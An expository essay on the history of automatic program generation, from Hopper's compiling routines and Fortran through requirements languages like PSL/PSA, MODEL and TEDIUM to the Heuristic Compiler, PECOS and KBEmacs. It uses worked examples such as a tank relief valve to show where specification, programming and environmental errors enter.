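# Automatic program generation from requirements: its history, methods and safety

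## What automatic programming means and where errors can enter

Automatic programming means using a machine to produce a program from a description that is closer to the user's purpose than code is. The description can be a mathematical formula, a list of the reports a business wants, a statement in logic, a set of worked examples, a diagram of a control system or a request in plain English. A system that does this is a generator. People have built generators since the early 1950s, and generated software now helps to fly aircraft, move payments and run medical equipment.

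The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automatic programming* gives much the same definition and adds that the meaning has changed. At first the term covered only the machine translation of an algorithm (a step-by-step method) that a person had already worked out and written down. Later it also covered constructing the algorithm itself from a compact statement of the problem, within some fixed class of problems. Much of the confusion about the term comes from using it for these two very different jobs.

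### From paper tape to Fortran

The idea of automatic programming is older than the electronic computer. In a note of July 1836, Charles Babbage wondered whether the punched cards that drove the mechanical calculating engine he was designing could be made to punch further cards (quoted in Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976, *The Early Development of Programming Languages*).

In the 1940s programmers fed programs into computers on paper tape that they punched themselves. The oldest paper on automatic programming known to David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, dates from that decade. In it, Saul Gorn of the Aberdeen Proving Ground in the United States concluded that automatic programming was feasible. The programmer would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes. Programmers now call such a system an assembler.

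Grace Hopper (1952), in *The Education of a Computer*, went much further. She worked at Remington Rand on the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, and wanted the programmer to be able to go back to being a mathematician. To do this, she used a library of subroutines, tested pieces of program that each do one job, such as computing a sine. In one of her examples, the mathematician splits the function y = e^(−x²) sin(cx) into steps small enough for the library: square x, take the exponential of minus the result, multiply x by c, take the sine of that, and multiply the exponential by the sine. For each step, he looks up a "call-number" in a catalogue, such as amc for multiplication by a constant. He writes it down with the step's number, its inputs and outputs, and the step to go to next if it is not the following one.

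A program that Hopper called a compiling routine of type A then builds the finished program. It finds each subroutine by its call-number, adds the instructions that carry quantities in and out, adjusts the memory addresses to suit the subroutine's position in the finished program, copies fixed constants unaltered, and records where each piece begins. A routine of type B takes the list of steps for a function and derives the list for the function's derivative. The mathematician can run it repeatedly to get the first n derivatives without working out the formulas himself.

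Hopper wrote, "The compiling routine is the programmer." She listed the removal of programming and transcription errors among its advantages, and estimated that with a well-stocked library, programming would take hours instead of weeks. Her claim about errors is fair for copying and address arithmetic, but it does not cover mistakes in the mathematician's own list of steps. If he had dropped the minus sign in the exponent, the type A routine would have correctly assembled a program for the wrong function. And a fault in a library subroutine, if it survived testing, would now appear in every program that used the subroutine.

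By 1954, "automatic programming" covered several kinds of tools. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that to many programmers it meant readable names for instructions and addresses, and to others it meant fetching subroutines from a library and filling in the addresses. He described the A-2 compiler, which Hopper's group had produced by 1953, as "largely a subroutine-fixer" at that date. The most popular systems imitated a more convenient computer than the real one. All of them made programs run five or ten times slower, and programmers had concluded that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs. They had also heard too many promises from promoters who, Backus recalled, credited their systems with an almost human grasp of what the user needed, when the systems did clerical work and were awkward to use.

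John Backus led the group at IBM that built Fortran, which reached customers in April 1957. The group presented it as "automatic coding" and argued for it on grounds of cost. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) estimated that preparing a problem made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving it on a large computer. Fortran let an engineer write a formula in notation close to that of a textbook. A translator program, now called a compiler, turned the formula into instructions for the IBM 704.

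Backus and colleagues also described one job, though they cautioned that a single case chosen by a system's own makers is a poor measure of its worth. A programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote the job in four hours, using 47 Fortran statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. He thought coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. When he ran the program, the output was wrong. He studied it and traced the error to a statement he had written himself, so the translation had not caused it. He corrected the statement, compiled again and got the right answer.

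Fortran spread quickly. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that about sixty 704 installations could use it and that it was thought to produce more than half of the instructions written for them. He estimated that it cut programming and debugging costs by about four to one, based on the records of one contract programming firm, since most installations could not say what their programming cost. He proposed two criteria for judging an automatic programming system, how easy it is to write programs for and how fast those programs run, and neither covers whether the programs are correct.

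The omission fits the project's early optimism. In a preliminary report of 1954, the developers had promised that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called this hopelessly optimistic and noted that, as a result, the first version IBM distributed was weak at catching even statements that broke the rules of the language. He also recalled that the translator rearranged programs so thoroughly to make them fast that its builders were often astonished by the output. Jumps appeared that corresponded to no statement in the source, and the same statement could produce many instructions in one program and none in another. A programmer could no longer check the translation by comparing the two texts line by line, and had to either trust the translator or test the result.

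### Parnas's remark on the term

In a 1985 set of essays arguing that nobody could build trustworthy software for American missile defence, Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". The history up to Fortran supports him. Gorn's codes, Hopper's call-numbers and Backus's formulas were all called automatic programming when they were new, but not once programmers took them for granted. His remark is also a useful reminder that someone still has to state what the machine should do, and if that statement lays out an algorithm, writing it is programming.

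It leaves out how much the descriptions differ in kind. A Fortran program lays out what to do and in what order, while a nonprocedural specification gives only the results the user wants, so the generator has to find a method. It may find none, or one that is far too slow. Parnas expected programs generated from such specifications to be woefully inefficient, and he pointed out that people make mistakes in writing specifications just as they do in writing algorithms. Both are reasons to doubt that the approach would be worthwhile, at least for the systems he had in mind, but neither shows that finding a method is the same as translating one.

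The remark also leaves out descriptions that have no fixed meaning. The rules of a programming language define what each legal statement does, so people who disagree about a compiler's output can check them. But a handful of examples or a sentence of English can fit many different programs. A generator given one of these has to choose among those programs, and it can choose one that fits the description completely but isn't what the user needed.

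### A tank and its relief valve

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A tank holds liquid under pressure. A computer reads a pressure sensor and controls a relief valve that releases pressure when opened.

The requirement is what people need to happen in the world: the valve must open when the pressure in the tank goes above a safe limit. The specification is a statement of the program's behaviour, precise enough to check the program against. Here it might read: if the sensor reading is greater than 8 bar, send the signal "open"; otherwise send "shut". The program is the text that carries this out. The Fortran of 1957 could not state the comparison directly, because, as Backus explained, the designers had no ">" symbol to work with. The decisive line would look like this:

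    IF (P - 8.0) 10, 10, 20

The computer subtracts 8 from the reading P. It jumps to statement 10 if the result is negative or zero, and to statement 20 if it is positive. Statement 10 shuts the valve and statement 20 opens it. The compiler translates all this into machine instructions.

The requirement is about the pressure in a tank, but the specification is about a number from a sensor. Meeting the specification therefore satisfies the requirement only if 8 bar is the right limit, the reading matches the pressure, the valve moves when signalled, and the opening is wide enough to release pressure faster than it builds up.

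Verification checks that the program meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification, and the system built from it, meet the real need. Suppose the tank can hold only 7 bar when the liquid is hot. A program that opens the valve exactly when the reading is above 8 bar passes verification, but the tank can still burst. An engineer could find the mistake only through validation, which here means finding out how the 8 bar limit was chosen and checking it against the tank's steel and the liquid's temperature.

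### Three places where errors enter

**From need to specification.** The wrong limit is an error of this sort, and an omission can do as much harm. The specification above shuts the valve as soon as the reading falls back to 8, so if the pressure hovers around that value, the valve will open and shut rapidly until it wears out. Comparing the program with its specification cannot expose such errors, because the program meets the specification and the specification itself is wrong. Validation can expose them, through review by the people who run the tank, a systematic search for hazards, simulation of the plant, and early trials with a prototype.

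**From specification to program.** Errors enter here when the programmer, human or machine, has a correct specification but gets the program wrong. Swapping the statement numbers in the Fortran line to read 20, 20, 10 leaves the valve open in normal running and shuts it when the pressure climbs. A subtler error comes from a naming rule in early Fortran, where a variable whose name began with any letter from I to N held only whole numbers. If the programmer copies the reading into a variable called N and compares that with 8, a pressure of 8.9 bar becomes 8 and the valve stays shut until the reading reaches 9. Both faulty versions are legal Fortran, so a compiler that lists violations of the language's rules will not report either error.

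Verification looks for errors that enter at this stage, and some methods catch more than others. A test suite, a finite set of inputs with expected results, might contain the readings 5, 8 and 12. It would expose the swapped numbers but miss the whole-number fault, since all three readings are whole already; a test at 8.5 would catch it. A proof that the program opens the valve for every reading above 8, and for no other, would rule out both faults. The Fortran group's 1954 report suggested a more modest check, which Backus quoted years later: "independently recreating the specifications for a problem from its FORTRAN formulation". Someone reads the program, writes down what it does, and compares that with what its author meant it to do. The compiler can also introduce errors at this stage through its own bugs, and a proof about the Fortran text does not cover the instructions that a faulty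 compiler produces from it.

**From program to running environment.** The system can fail even if the program is correct. Scale may block the pipe to the sensor, so that the reading stays at 6 bar while the tank rises to 9. The valve may rust shut, or another task may occupy the processor for ten seconds while the pressure rises. A maintenance crew may fit a new sensor that reports in megapascals, so that 8 bar arrives as 0.8 and the valve will not open until the tank reaches 80 bar. In each case the program is unchanged, and any earlier proof about it still holds. Testing with the actual sensor, computer and valve, including tests with deliberately introduced faults, catches these problems. Measuring response times and inspecting the equipment in service also help. A second, spring-operated relief valve that needs no software protects the tank if these checks miss a fault.

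The boundaries between types of error are not always sharp. One engineer may call the blocked sensor a failure of the environment, while another may say the specification should have covered a reading that never changes. Both can be right, and it may be worth both cleaning the pipe and adding a rule that opens the valve when the reading looks implausible. Identifying what was missing still matters, because a crew that only cleans the pipe leaves the same gap in the specification for the next sensor fault.

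A generator changes who can make which mistake. Fortran automated the last step from specification to program but left the choice of statements to the programmer, and the man with 47 statements made his mistake in that choice. A generator that starts from the specification also chooses the statements, but if the specification gives a wrong limit of 8 bar, the program will use it. If the user instead types "open the valve when the pressure gets too high", the generator has to supply the limit as well. In that case nobody has written a specification, and the program cannot be verified until someone does. Someone who knows the tank has to judge whether the generator's limit is safe.

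## Business programs generated from information requirements

A company that wants a computer system usually knows which documents the system should produce, such as invoices, payslips or a daily list of goods to reorder. An information requirement describes these outputs as data and states where the data comes from, how much there is and when each output is due. From the late 1950s, several groups tried to generate programs from such requirements. Business programs contain little difficult mathematics, and much of the labour goes into reading files, matching records and laying out results. The groups hoped that a machine could work out these steps from a description of the files and reports.

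Patricia Goldberg of IBM, in a paper titled *Automatic Programming* like the one by Backus, showed why generating business programs from information requirements would be useful. In her example, a company issues one invoice for each order it receives. In PL/I, a general-purpose IBM language, the program is a loop over the orders with an inner loop over the items. Then the company decides to send each customer a single invoice for all their orders. The programmer now has to group the orders by customer, merge repeated items and add a second loop over the groups. Goldberg thought it would probably be easier to write a new program than to alter the old one, though the requirement had changed by only a few words.

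Her group at IBM was designing a Business Definition Language, in which the user describes each field of the output and says where its value comes from. In this language the change really is only a few words. "ONE PER Order" becomes "ONE PER Like Orders", and another line defines like orders as those with the same customer number. The PL/I program for the first task, at least as printed, mistakenly adds up unit prices without multiplying them by quantities, so a customer who ordered ten lamps would be charged for one. The Business Definition Language version adds up the right column, although the language would not have stopped the user from naming the wrong one.

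### From the Information Algebra to ISDOS

Young and Kent proposed one of the first general schemes of this sort in 1958, according to Leavenworth and Sammet's *An Overview of Nonprocedural Languages*. A committee of CODASYL, the industry body behind the business language COBOL, built on this work and published the Information Algebra in 1962. The algebra treats each file as a set of entities, called an area, and a program as a transformation from input areas to output areas. A few people experimented with it, but nobody developed it enough for significant use.

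The committee had hoped for a language with no procedure in it at all, and its published payroll program looks like a pure statement of results. But net pay depends on gross pay, so a computer has to calculate gross pay first whatever the notation. The committee accepted, with great reluctance, that "nonprocedural" is a matter of degree. A machine can, however, use these dependencies to find a workable order itself. In 1966 Homer proposed a system that would do this, letting the user list inputs, functions and outputs in any sequence. Leavenworth and Sammet did not know whether anyone had built it.

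Computer manufacturers started with the work of the systems analyst, who interviews managers and writes down what a new system must do. *Problem Statement Language and Analyzer Concepts and Recommendations* (Fortin, 1973), written for the US Air Force, compares two of their schemes. Accurately Defined Systems (ADS), from National Cash Register, gave analysts set formats for their requirements, but people had to do all the checking. IBM's Time Automated Grid (TAG) had a program that analysed the requirements and printed useful reports for designers, but analysts had to enter everything in complicated tables.

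Daniel Teichroew's group at the University of Michigan wanted to combine the advantages of both. Their project, the Information System Design and Optimization System (ISDOS), had four main parts. An analyst would write the requirements in the Problem Statement Language (PSL), and the Problem Statement Analyzer (PSA) would check them. An optimizer called SODA would help choose the design, and a code generator would write the programs.

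Ho and Nunamaker (1974), in *Requirements statement Language principles for automatic programming*, set out the general reasoning behind such projects. They argued that automatic programming starts with a statement of information requirements, written in a language that lets people state what a system must deliver without stating the procedures for delivering it. They drew up a formal description of an information processing system and derived from it what such a language must express and what its analyzer must do. Hopper and Backus had started from a formula that somebody had already worked out. Ho and Nunamaker started earlier, when people are still deciding what they need, which is also when the errors that are hardest to remove are made.

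### A problem statement unit and its checks

In PSL, the whole planned system is a Problem, which the analyst can divide into subproblems nested to any depth. Each subproblem contains problem statement units, and a unit usually describes one group of input or output data. For example, if a shop wanted a reorder list every evening, the unit describing that list would have up to four sections.

The Identification section records who wrote the unit and when, where the data come from, and who receives the list. PSA did not process this section, which helps people trace a requirement back to its author.

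The Requirements section names the principal data set, here REORDER-LIST, and gives its timing and volume. The shop might ask for one list a day, at six in the evening, with about 400 lines.

The Define section identifies the data elements on the list, such as ITEM-NUMBER and ORDER-QUANTITY, and any groups of elements that belong together. It can also specify each element's format with a COBOL-style "picture", in which 9999 stands for a four-digit number.

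The optional Compute section describes how the system derives some elements from others. PSL provided arithmetic and logical expressions for this, so the shop could have written out its rule for how much to reorder. But at the time of Fortin's study, PSA accepted only a statement that one element is a function of others. It could record that ORDER-QUANTITY depends on STOCK and MINIMUM, but not the formula, so even a finished code generator could not have generated the calculation.

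PSA's second version produced eight reports. Several just rearranged the input: a numbered listing, a table of synonyms, and a directory of every name and the units that use it. The directory also flagged inconsistent uses of data. If the shop asks for SUPPLIER-PHONE on its list, but no input supplies it and no function computes it, PSA prints an error. Another report compared times and warned of outputs due before their inputs, such as a list due at six that needs sales figures sent in at seven.

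Finding such gaps early saves money. Petrie (1980), in *The Utilization of Requirement Statement Methodologies in the United States Navy*, cites a Defense Department estimate that correcting a design error during operation costs eight or nine times as much as correcting it during detailed design. But PSA could compare the requirements only with one another, so the unit would pass every check even if the buyers needed the supplier's telephone number and nobody had asked for it.

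The rest of ISDOS was in much poorer shape. Fortin's report for the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the Air Force, came out in March 1973 but refers to September 1972 as in the future, so its account may be a few months older. SODA needed 1.5 million bytes of memory, which made it impractical to run, and it had no connection to PSA. Nobody had written the code generator or used PSL and PSA on a real design project. Fortin thought that people could learn PSL in a week or two and that it would be valuable for stating requirements, but doubted whether PSA's reports held enough analysis to help someone design files, terminals or security.

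ISDOS had therefore built only the first of Ho and Nunamaker's steps, not the others needed for automatic programming. By 1980 Petrie counted PSL/PSA as one of the two more mature systems of its kind. He also reported that people had used requirements languages mainly for documentation, because they lacked the means to analyse what they wrote in them.

### The Pennsylvania file-conversion processor

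A group under Noah Prywes at the University of Pennsylvania fully automated one narrow job, writing programs that convert files from one format to another. *Research on Automatic Program Generation* (Ramirez, Rin and colleagues, 1974) describes the group's processor, which writes these programs in PL/1. Companies needed them whenever they changed software and the new software could not read the old tapes.

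The user describes the source and target files in a Data Description Language, specifying which fields each record contains, how long they are, which are optional or repeated, and which source field supplies each target field. The user writes routines in a Data Manipulation Language, a subset of PL/1, for operations that aren't built into the processor, such as an unusual conversion or a test of whether to accept a record.

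The processor works in two phases. It first reads the descriptions, reports any statement that breaks the language's rules, and stores the rest in tables. It then uses the tables to write a PL/1 program that declares the data, locates each field in a source record, and moves each value into the target record. It merges in the user's own routines, and an ordinary PL/1 compiler compiles the result.

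Every program the processor writes follows the same plan. It reads a record and works out where each field starts and ends. A field's length may be constant, or the program may have to look for a marker character, consult another field or call the user's routine. The program then collects the values for the target record, converts those that need it, writes the record and goes on to the next. Ramirez had worked out the file conversion method once, by hand, so the processor only had to fill in the details. This largely explains why the group could finish a generator while ISDOS, which aimed at business systems in general, could not.

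For one sample job in the report, a trained person took 40 minutes to write the statements and needed three runs to get a program free of bugs. The generated program ran about as efficiently as one written by hand. But while 30 of the statements described data, the other 125, about four-fifths of the total, manipulated it and were written in a subset of PL/1, with the usual opportunities for error. Ramirez and colleagues called the results gratifying but acknowledged that these were subjective impressions and that they had not measured reliability systematically.

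The processor could handle only one sequential input file and one sequential output file, but most business programs need several of each. The group could change the input language quickly because another program generated the part of the processor that analyses the language's syntax. Switching to a modified data description language took them less than a week. They still had to write the code-generating routines by hand, and Prywes saw this as the least developed part of the technology.

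### A stock-reorder program in MODEL

The group's later system, MODEL, lets the user state calculations as equations, in any order. Prywes and Pnueli's *Compilation of Nonprocedural Specifications into Computer Programs* (1983) describes a compiler that turns such specifications into PL/1 or Cobol. Szymanski's *Beyond Ada* describes a later version that produces Ada, a language designed for embedded real-time systems.

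The invented shop's reorder list shows what the compiler has to do. A stock file has one record for each item, with the quantity on hand in the morning, the quantity sold during the day, the minimum the shop wants to keep, the target level and the price. In simplified notation, the specification could read:

    TOTAL(i) = TOTAL(i-1) + COST(i),  where TOTAL(0) = 0
    COST(i)  = ORDER(i) * PRICE(i)
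    ORDER(i) = TARGET(i) - LEFT(i)  if LEFT(i) < MINIMUM(i),  otherwise 0
    LEFT(i)  = ONHAND(i) - SOLD(i)

Suppose the first item started the day with 50 on hand and sold 35, with a minimum of 20, a target of 60 and a price of 2. That leaves 15, which is below the minimum, so the shop orders 45 at a cost of 90. The equations are listed in the reverse of the order of calculation. Fortran statements in that order would use values that had not been calculated yet, but the order of the equations doesn't matter because they are all true at once.

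The compiler first builds a dependency graph. Arrows run from ONHAND and SOLD to LEFT, from LEFT, MINIMUM and TARGET to ORDER, from ORDER and PRICE to COST, and from COST to TOTAL. TOTAL also has an arrow to itself, because each running total is computed from the previous one. Each node represents the values for all items, so the graph is the same size for 20,000 items as for ten.

The compiler then checks for completeness and consistency. If the stock file has no PRICE field and no equation defines one, the graph contains a value with no source, a fault that PSA also looked for. Two different equations for LEFT would contradict each other. The compiler also carries properties from node to node. The stock file has one record per item, so LEFT, ORDER and COST must each have one value per item, and an equation that treats COST as a single number is inconsistent. The documentation, *Model Program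 Generator* (1982), describes how the processor reported which statements the user needed to add or change. The processor also printed a cross-reference, the range of each subscript and an outline of the program that resembled a flowchart.

Then the compiler puts the calculations in order. The graph allows only one sequence here: LEFT, ORDER, COST, TOTAL. The simplest program would go through the whole file four times, once for each equation, and store 80,000 intermediate values for 20,000 items. But the calculations for each item use only that item's values and the previous total, so the compiler can merge the four loops into one and keep only a few numbers in memory. A larger program may have many possible ways to merge loops, and finding the one that saves the most memory is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method is always fast. Szymanski's compiler uses a rule of thumb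 to find a good arrangement, though not necessarily the best.

The last step writes out the loop and the input and output commands. For the shop, the generated program would amount to this:

    total = 0
    for each record in the stock file:
        left = onhand - sold
        if left < minimum: order = target - left
        otherwise: order = 0
        cost = order * price
        total = total + cost
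        write the order line
    write total

If the shop later sets a budget and wants to reduce every order in proportion when the total exceeds it, the user adds one or two equations. The program can't reduce the first order until it has computed the total, so it now needs a second loop, which the compiler determines from the graph. Goldberg's invoices required the same kind of rearrangement, but the programmer had to do it.

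Szymanski writes that experience showed the consistency checks located 80–90% of the non-syntax errors made while developing a program. He gives no counts to support the figure, and it doesn't measure how many errors remain in finished programs. The checks miss some kinds of error. For example, if the user types "greater than" instead of "less than" in the third equation, every arrow in the graph stays the same, and the shop reorders goods it already has plenty of.

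The specification above also has a worse fault: it ignores goods already on order. This is easy to miss because each line looks sensible. The program orders 45 of the first item on Monday evening. If deliveries take three days, 15 are still in stock on Tuesday even if no more are sold, so the program orders another 45, and 45 more on Wednesday. The specification is complete and consistent, and the generated program carries it out exactly. A buyer who read a few days of trial lists would probably notice the repeated orders.

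### Prywes's forecast of an 80% cut by 1985

In a survey that forms the last part of Ramirez and colleagues' report, Prywes described how automation could reduce the cost of developing software by 80% by 1985.

The 80% figure came from two trends. Spending on new computers in the United States was growing by about 10% a year, enough to quadruple it between 1970 and 1985. Software cost twice as much as hardware in 1970, and one projection had it costing ten times as much as hardware by 1985. Together, these trends implied a twentyfold increase in programming labour. To limit that increase to the fourfold growth in hardware, each piece of software would have to take 80% less labour. The figure was therefore primarily the cut that Prywes thought the industry needed. He admitted that the growth projections were unreliable, since they applied a study of the Air Force's future needs to the whole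 economy.

He then looked for where the savings might come from. By his estimate, 8% of a project's cost went on deciding what management needed, 22% on specifying the system's functions, 15% on designing files and dividing the work into program modules, 25% on writing and debugging the modules, and 30% on putting them together and installing the system. He expected automation to arrive in four stages, starting with the writing of programs:

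| Stage of automation | Share of total cost removed | Prywes's view of its prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Writing program modules | 32% | Under way, wide use by 1985 |
| Designing files and modules | 15% | Under way, with human guidance at first |
| Specifying the system's functions | 22% | Partly automatic, led by business specialists |
| Determining what is needed | 11% | Open research questions |

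The last two rows make up 33 of the 80 percentage points, and Prywes wrote that he could not confidently foresee that work being automated effectively, so he expressed confidence in only a 47% cut. He thought Robert Balzer's proposal for a computer that would learn about a business through conversation in English was far from proven. The calculation also left out maintenance, which he treated as a separate phase after development. According to a Defense Department report that Petrie cites, 60–70% of the department's software spending came after testing and delivery. At that rate, an 80% cut in development would reduce lifetime cost by only 24–32%, unless generated programs were also cheaper to change.

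Some of what Prywes hoped for reached the market. Report generators, which produce a printing program from a description of a report's layout, were already in use. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, vendors added fourth-generation languages such as FOCUS and Natural, in which a few lines could define a database query, a data-entry screen or a report. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools stored diagrams and data definitions for a planned system and checked them against each other, much as PSA had, and some also generated COBOL. The generation labels were partly marketing; *The Model Concept*, a manual for non-programmers, called MODEL a fifth-generation language.

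But these products did not automate programming in general. In 1986, Blum and Sigillito noted in *An Expert System for Designing Information Systems* that many commercial products could generate fairly simple systems for inexperienced users. They also estimated, without giving data, that over 90% of the development cycle went into turning a problem statement into something a machine can translate, and the only step they called fully automated was the final translation. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with the wide use of automatic program design that Prywes expected by 1985.

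For some programs the savings may have been even larger than Prywes forecast. Bruce Blum's generator, TEDIUM, produces interactive information systems. Blum and Sigillito report that implementing a well-known one-semester exercise with TEDIUM took 28 hours, compared with between 325 and 771 hours otherwise, a saving of more than 90%. TEDIUM applications were also about a twentieth the size of COBOL ones and a quarter the size of those in MUMPS, a language common in hospital computing. However, the three evaluations they cite are all papers by Blum, and one exercise cannot separate the effect of the tool from the skill of the person using it. Prywes had observed that the costs of similar projects commonly differed by a factor of two, and sometimes by as much as twenty, depending on how well people planned and carried them out.

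As a forecast for the industry, the 80% figure was wrong, and by Prywes's own reasoning it was always likely to be. Generators saved the most work where someone had already worked out a standard method for a narrow class of programs, such as file conversion or database screens. They saved much less of the work of deciding what a system should do.

Prywes also discussed an alternative to generators, in which a customer adapts prefabricated programs by filling in questionnaires and choosing components. Manufacturers already sold small systems of this kind to wholesalers. He objected that customers had to fit their business to the package. As a test of one such design, an inventory-control system, he asked whether it could have produced a program to manage oil stocks during the shortages at the end of 1973. The rules would have had to change within weeks from replenishing stock to rationing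 it. The reorder equations above would fail this test as they stand, but a user of MODEL could at least rewrite them.

### Generated software in a cancer centre

TEDIUM is also an early example of program generation used where mistakes could hurt people. Blum directed the clinical information systems division at the Johns Hopkins School of Medicine from 1977 to 1983, and TEDIUM came into use in 1980. By 1986 its largest product, a system of 5,000 generated programs, was running at the Johns Hopkins Oncology Center and served 60 clinical terminals. The system's database covered a quarter of a million days of therapy, and it helped manage the care of 2,000 patients at a time.

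This is good evidence that a generator could produce a large system that a hospital was willing to rely on. It does not show how safe the system was, because Blum and Sigillito give sizes and working hours but not how many faults the generated programs had or how often wrong information reached a doctor or nurse. Without such counts, and a comparison with similar systems written by hand, nobody can say whether generation made the centre's software more or less reliable.

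In their account, a machine can take over verification but can only assist with validation, where they expected the main danger to lie. They call this danger application risk, meaning that a correctly built system may not suit the people who have to use it. A fast generator helps indirectly, because designers can produce an early version, let the staff try it and change the specification before much depends on it. But the generator can't check whether a screen that the staff find convenient is also clinically right.

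Military projects took up the same ideas but emphasised checking more than generation. Petrie describes a requirements method that the contractor TRW developed for American ballistic missile defence, with its own requirements language and tools for simulation, consistency analysis and reports. It was meant to produce testable requirements before anyone designed the software. Szymanski proposed the Ada version of MODEL for mission-critical systems and included a tool that estimates, before each program runs on the target machine, whether it will meet its time limits. He names no system in service that used it.

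TEDIUM's users had to make all the design decisions, and Blum and Sigillito also wanted to automate some of those. They were working on an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, to sit between the user's description and the generator. Suppose a specification stores employee records by number, but one of its processes looks them up by name. An experienced designer would see that the system needs an index of names, a program to keep it up to date, and another to find the matching employee from part of a name. The expert system would use rules to draw the same conclusions. Blum and Sigillito expected it to make designs more consistent and reduce errors, but in 1986 they were still working on prototypes.

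## Programs that copy how programmers work

Blum and Sigillito wanted their expert system to make the choices an experienced designer would make. Since 1961, other researchers had been trying a similar approach to programming, working out what programmers do when they write code and building generators that did the same.

### Simon's Heuristic Compiler

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote the Heuristic Compiler in 1961. He, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had a theory of how people solve problems, called means-ends analysis. A person compares what they have with what they want, finds an action that would reduce the difference, and repeats this until no difference remains. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new problem. Simon wanted to know whether programming works this way too, and said he was not offering a practical compiler.

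In *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026) describe how they got the program running again from a printout dated July 1961. The program writes routines in IPL-V, an early language for handling lists of symbols. A user can describe a routine by its states, meaning which memory cells it changes and what each cell holds before and after. One of Simon's examples is J3, a routine that sets a signal to minus. The signal is the top symbol of a stack in cell H5. After the routine runs, the top symbol must be J3, which stands for minus, and the rest of the stack must be unchanged.

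The compiler works out the routine as follows:

1. It compares H5 before and after and looks for the largest difference. The top symbol has changed, so it classes the difference as a replacement.
2. It looks up an operator for replacements and finds REPLACE, which puts a symbol from the communication cell, where IPL-V routines pass values to each other, on top of another cell in place of the old one. For H5, this gives the instruction 20H5.
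3. REPLACE only gives the right result if the communication cell already holds J3, so getting it there is a new problem. This time the difference is an addition, the operator is LOAD, and the instruction is 10J3.
4. It checks whether anything still differs after REPLACE. Nothing does, so it puts the instructions in order and adds a 0 to end the routine.

The finished routine is 10J3, 20H5, 0. The compiler found the last instruction first, as a person might when working backwards from a goal. But its only operators were LOAD and REPLACE, so it could do little with state descriptions.

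Another part of the compiler starts from a functional description, which names a job, such as inserting an item at the end of a list. It looks for a routine that already does the job and adapts it. In one of Simon's examples, the list is an attribute of something else, as a person might have a list of telephone numbers. The compiler already has J10, which finds the value of an attribute, and J65, which adds an item to a list. It writes instructions that run J10 to find the list and then J65 to add the item. Simon concluded that functional descriptions were usually more natural for higher-level work and easier to turn into code. However, the method fails if the compiler has no routine for the same job.

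### Four hundred rules in PECOS

At Stanford University in the 1970s, David Barstow tried to write down much more of what programmers know. His system, PECOS, contained about four hundred rules on elementary symbolic programming, such as how to store a collection, go through its members or sort them. The user supplied an abstract algorithm, and PECOS applied one rule after another, each making part of the algorithm more concrete, until it was a program in the language Lisp.

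Suppose the algorithm has to find the names that appear on both lists. A simple program searches the second list for each name on the first, which takes up to a million comparisons if each list has 1,000 names. Using PECOS's technique of attaching a mark to an item, a program can instead mark every name on the first list, then go through the second list once and pick out the marked names, which takes about 2,000 steps. This method, which programmers thought of as a trick, followed from PECOS's general rules.

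When several rules applied, PECOS could write several versions of the program, and a person or a companion system, LIBRA, chose among them. A person still had to supply the algorithm, and PECOS's four hundred rules covered only the elementary part of one kind of programming.

### A square root in seven commands

The Programmer's Apprentice project began at MIT in the mid-1970s. Richard Waters explained in *KBEmacs: Where's the AI?* that the project's members thought it would be a long time before a program could match an expert programmer. They aimed for an assistant that would handle routine details and leave the design decisions to the programmer. By 1984 they had KBEmacs, an editor that helped people write programs in Lisp and Ada.

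KBEmacs has a library of standard methods, which the project called cliches. Each cliche has a fixed structure with holes for the parts that vary. Successive approximation, for example, is a loop that keeps improving a guess until it is good enough. The programmer fills in the first guess, the way to improve it and the test for stopping.

The library stores cliches as plans rather than text. A plan is a kind of flowchart that shows how data and control pass between steps. *A Knowledge-Based Program Editor* (Waters, 1981) described an early version of the system with an analyzer that turned program text into a plan, an editor that changed the plan, and a coder that turned the plan back into text.

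One of KBEmacs's self-tests builds a square-root program from three cliches: successive approximation, averaging, and equality within a margin. It takes seven commands in stylised English:

| Command, in brief | Holes left to fill |
|---|---|
| Clear the database | None yet |
| Define MYSQRT with input NUM | The whole program |
| Use successive approximation | First guess, improvement, stopping test |
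| First guess: 1 | Improvement, stopping test |
| Improvement: average the guess and NUM / guess | Stopping test |
| Stopping test: guess squared equals NUM within a margin | Margin |
| Margin: 0.0001 | None |

KBEmacs then writes a Lisp program that amounts to this:

    guess = 1
    repeat:
        if |guess * guess - num| < 0.0001: return guess
        guess = (guess + num / guess) / 2

If NUM is 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142157, and the program returns the last one, which is correct to five decimal places. KBEmacs can also use the plan to print an English description of the program.

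The cliche handles the loop, but it can't ensure that the programmer's choices suit the numbers people will enter. The square root of 0.0001 is 0.01, but this program returns about 0.0117, which is 17% too high. The margin of 0.0001 is far too large for such a small number. If someone enters −2, the program never returns an answer, because no square comes close to −2.

Waters (1985) reported in *KBEmacs* that the commands could be up to ten times shorter than the program they described. In the best-known demonstration, five commands produced an Ada program that prints a report on equipment repairs.

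### What ran again in 2026

Once Shrager and colleagues had the Heuristic Compiler running, it produced exactly the code that Simon had published for the list example, but at first it could not compile J3. In the 1961 printout, J3 has both a functional description and a state description, and the compiler always uses the functional one when both are present. It found no similar routine to adapt, so it stopped without trying the state description. When the team removed the functional description, the compiler produced the published code. They suspect that Simon got his result from an earlier version of the program, in which J3 had only a state description. They have not yet run the part that appears to have been Simon's attempt to let the compiler read English.

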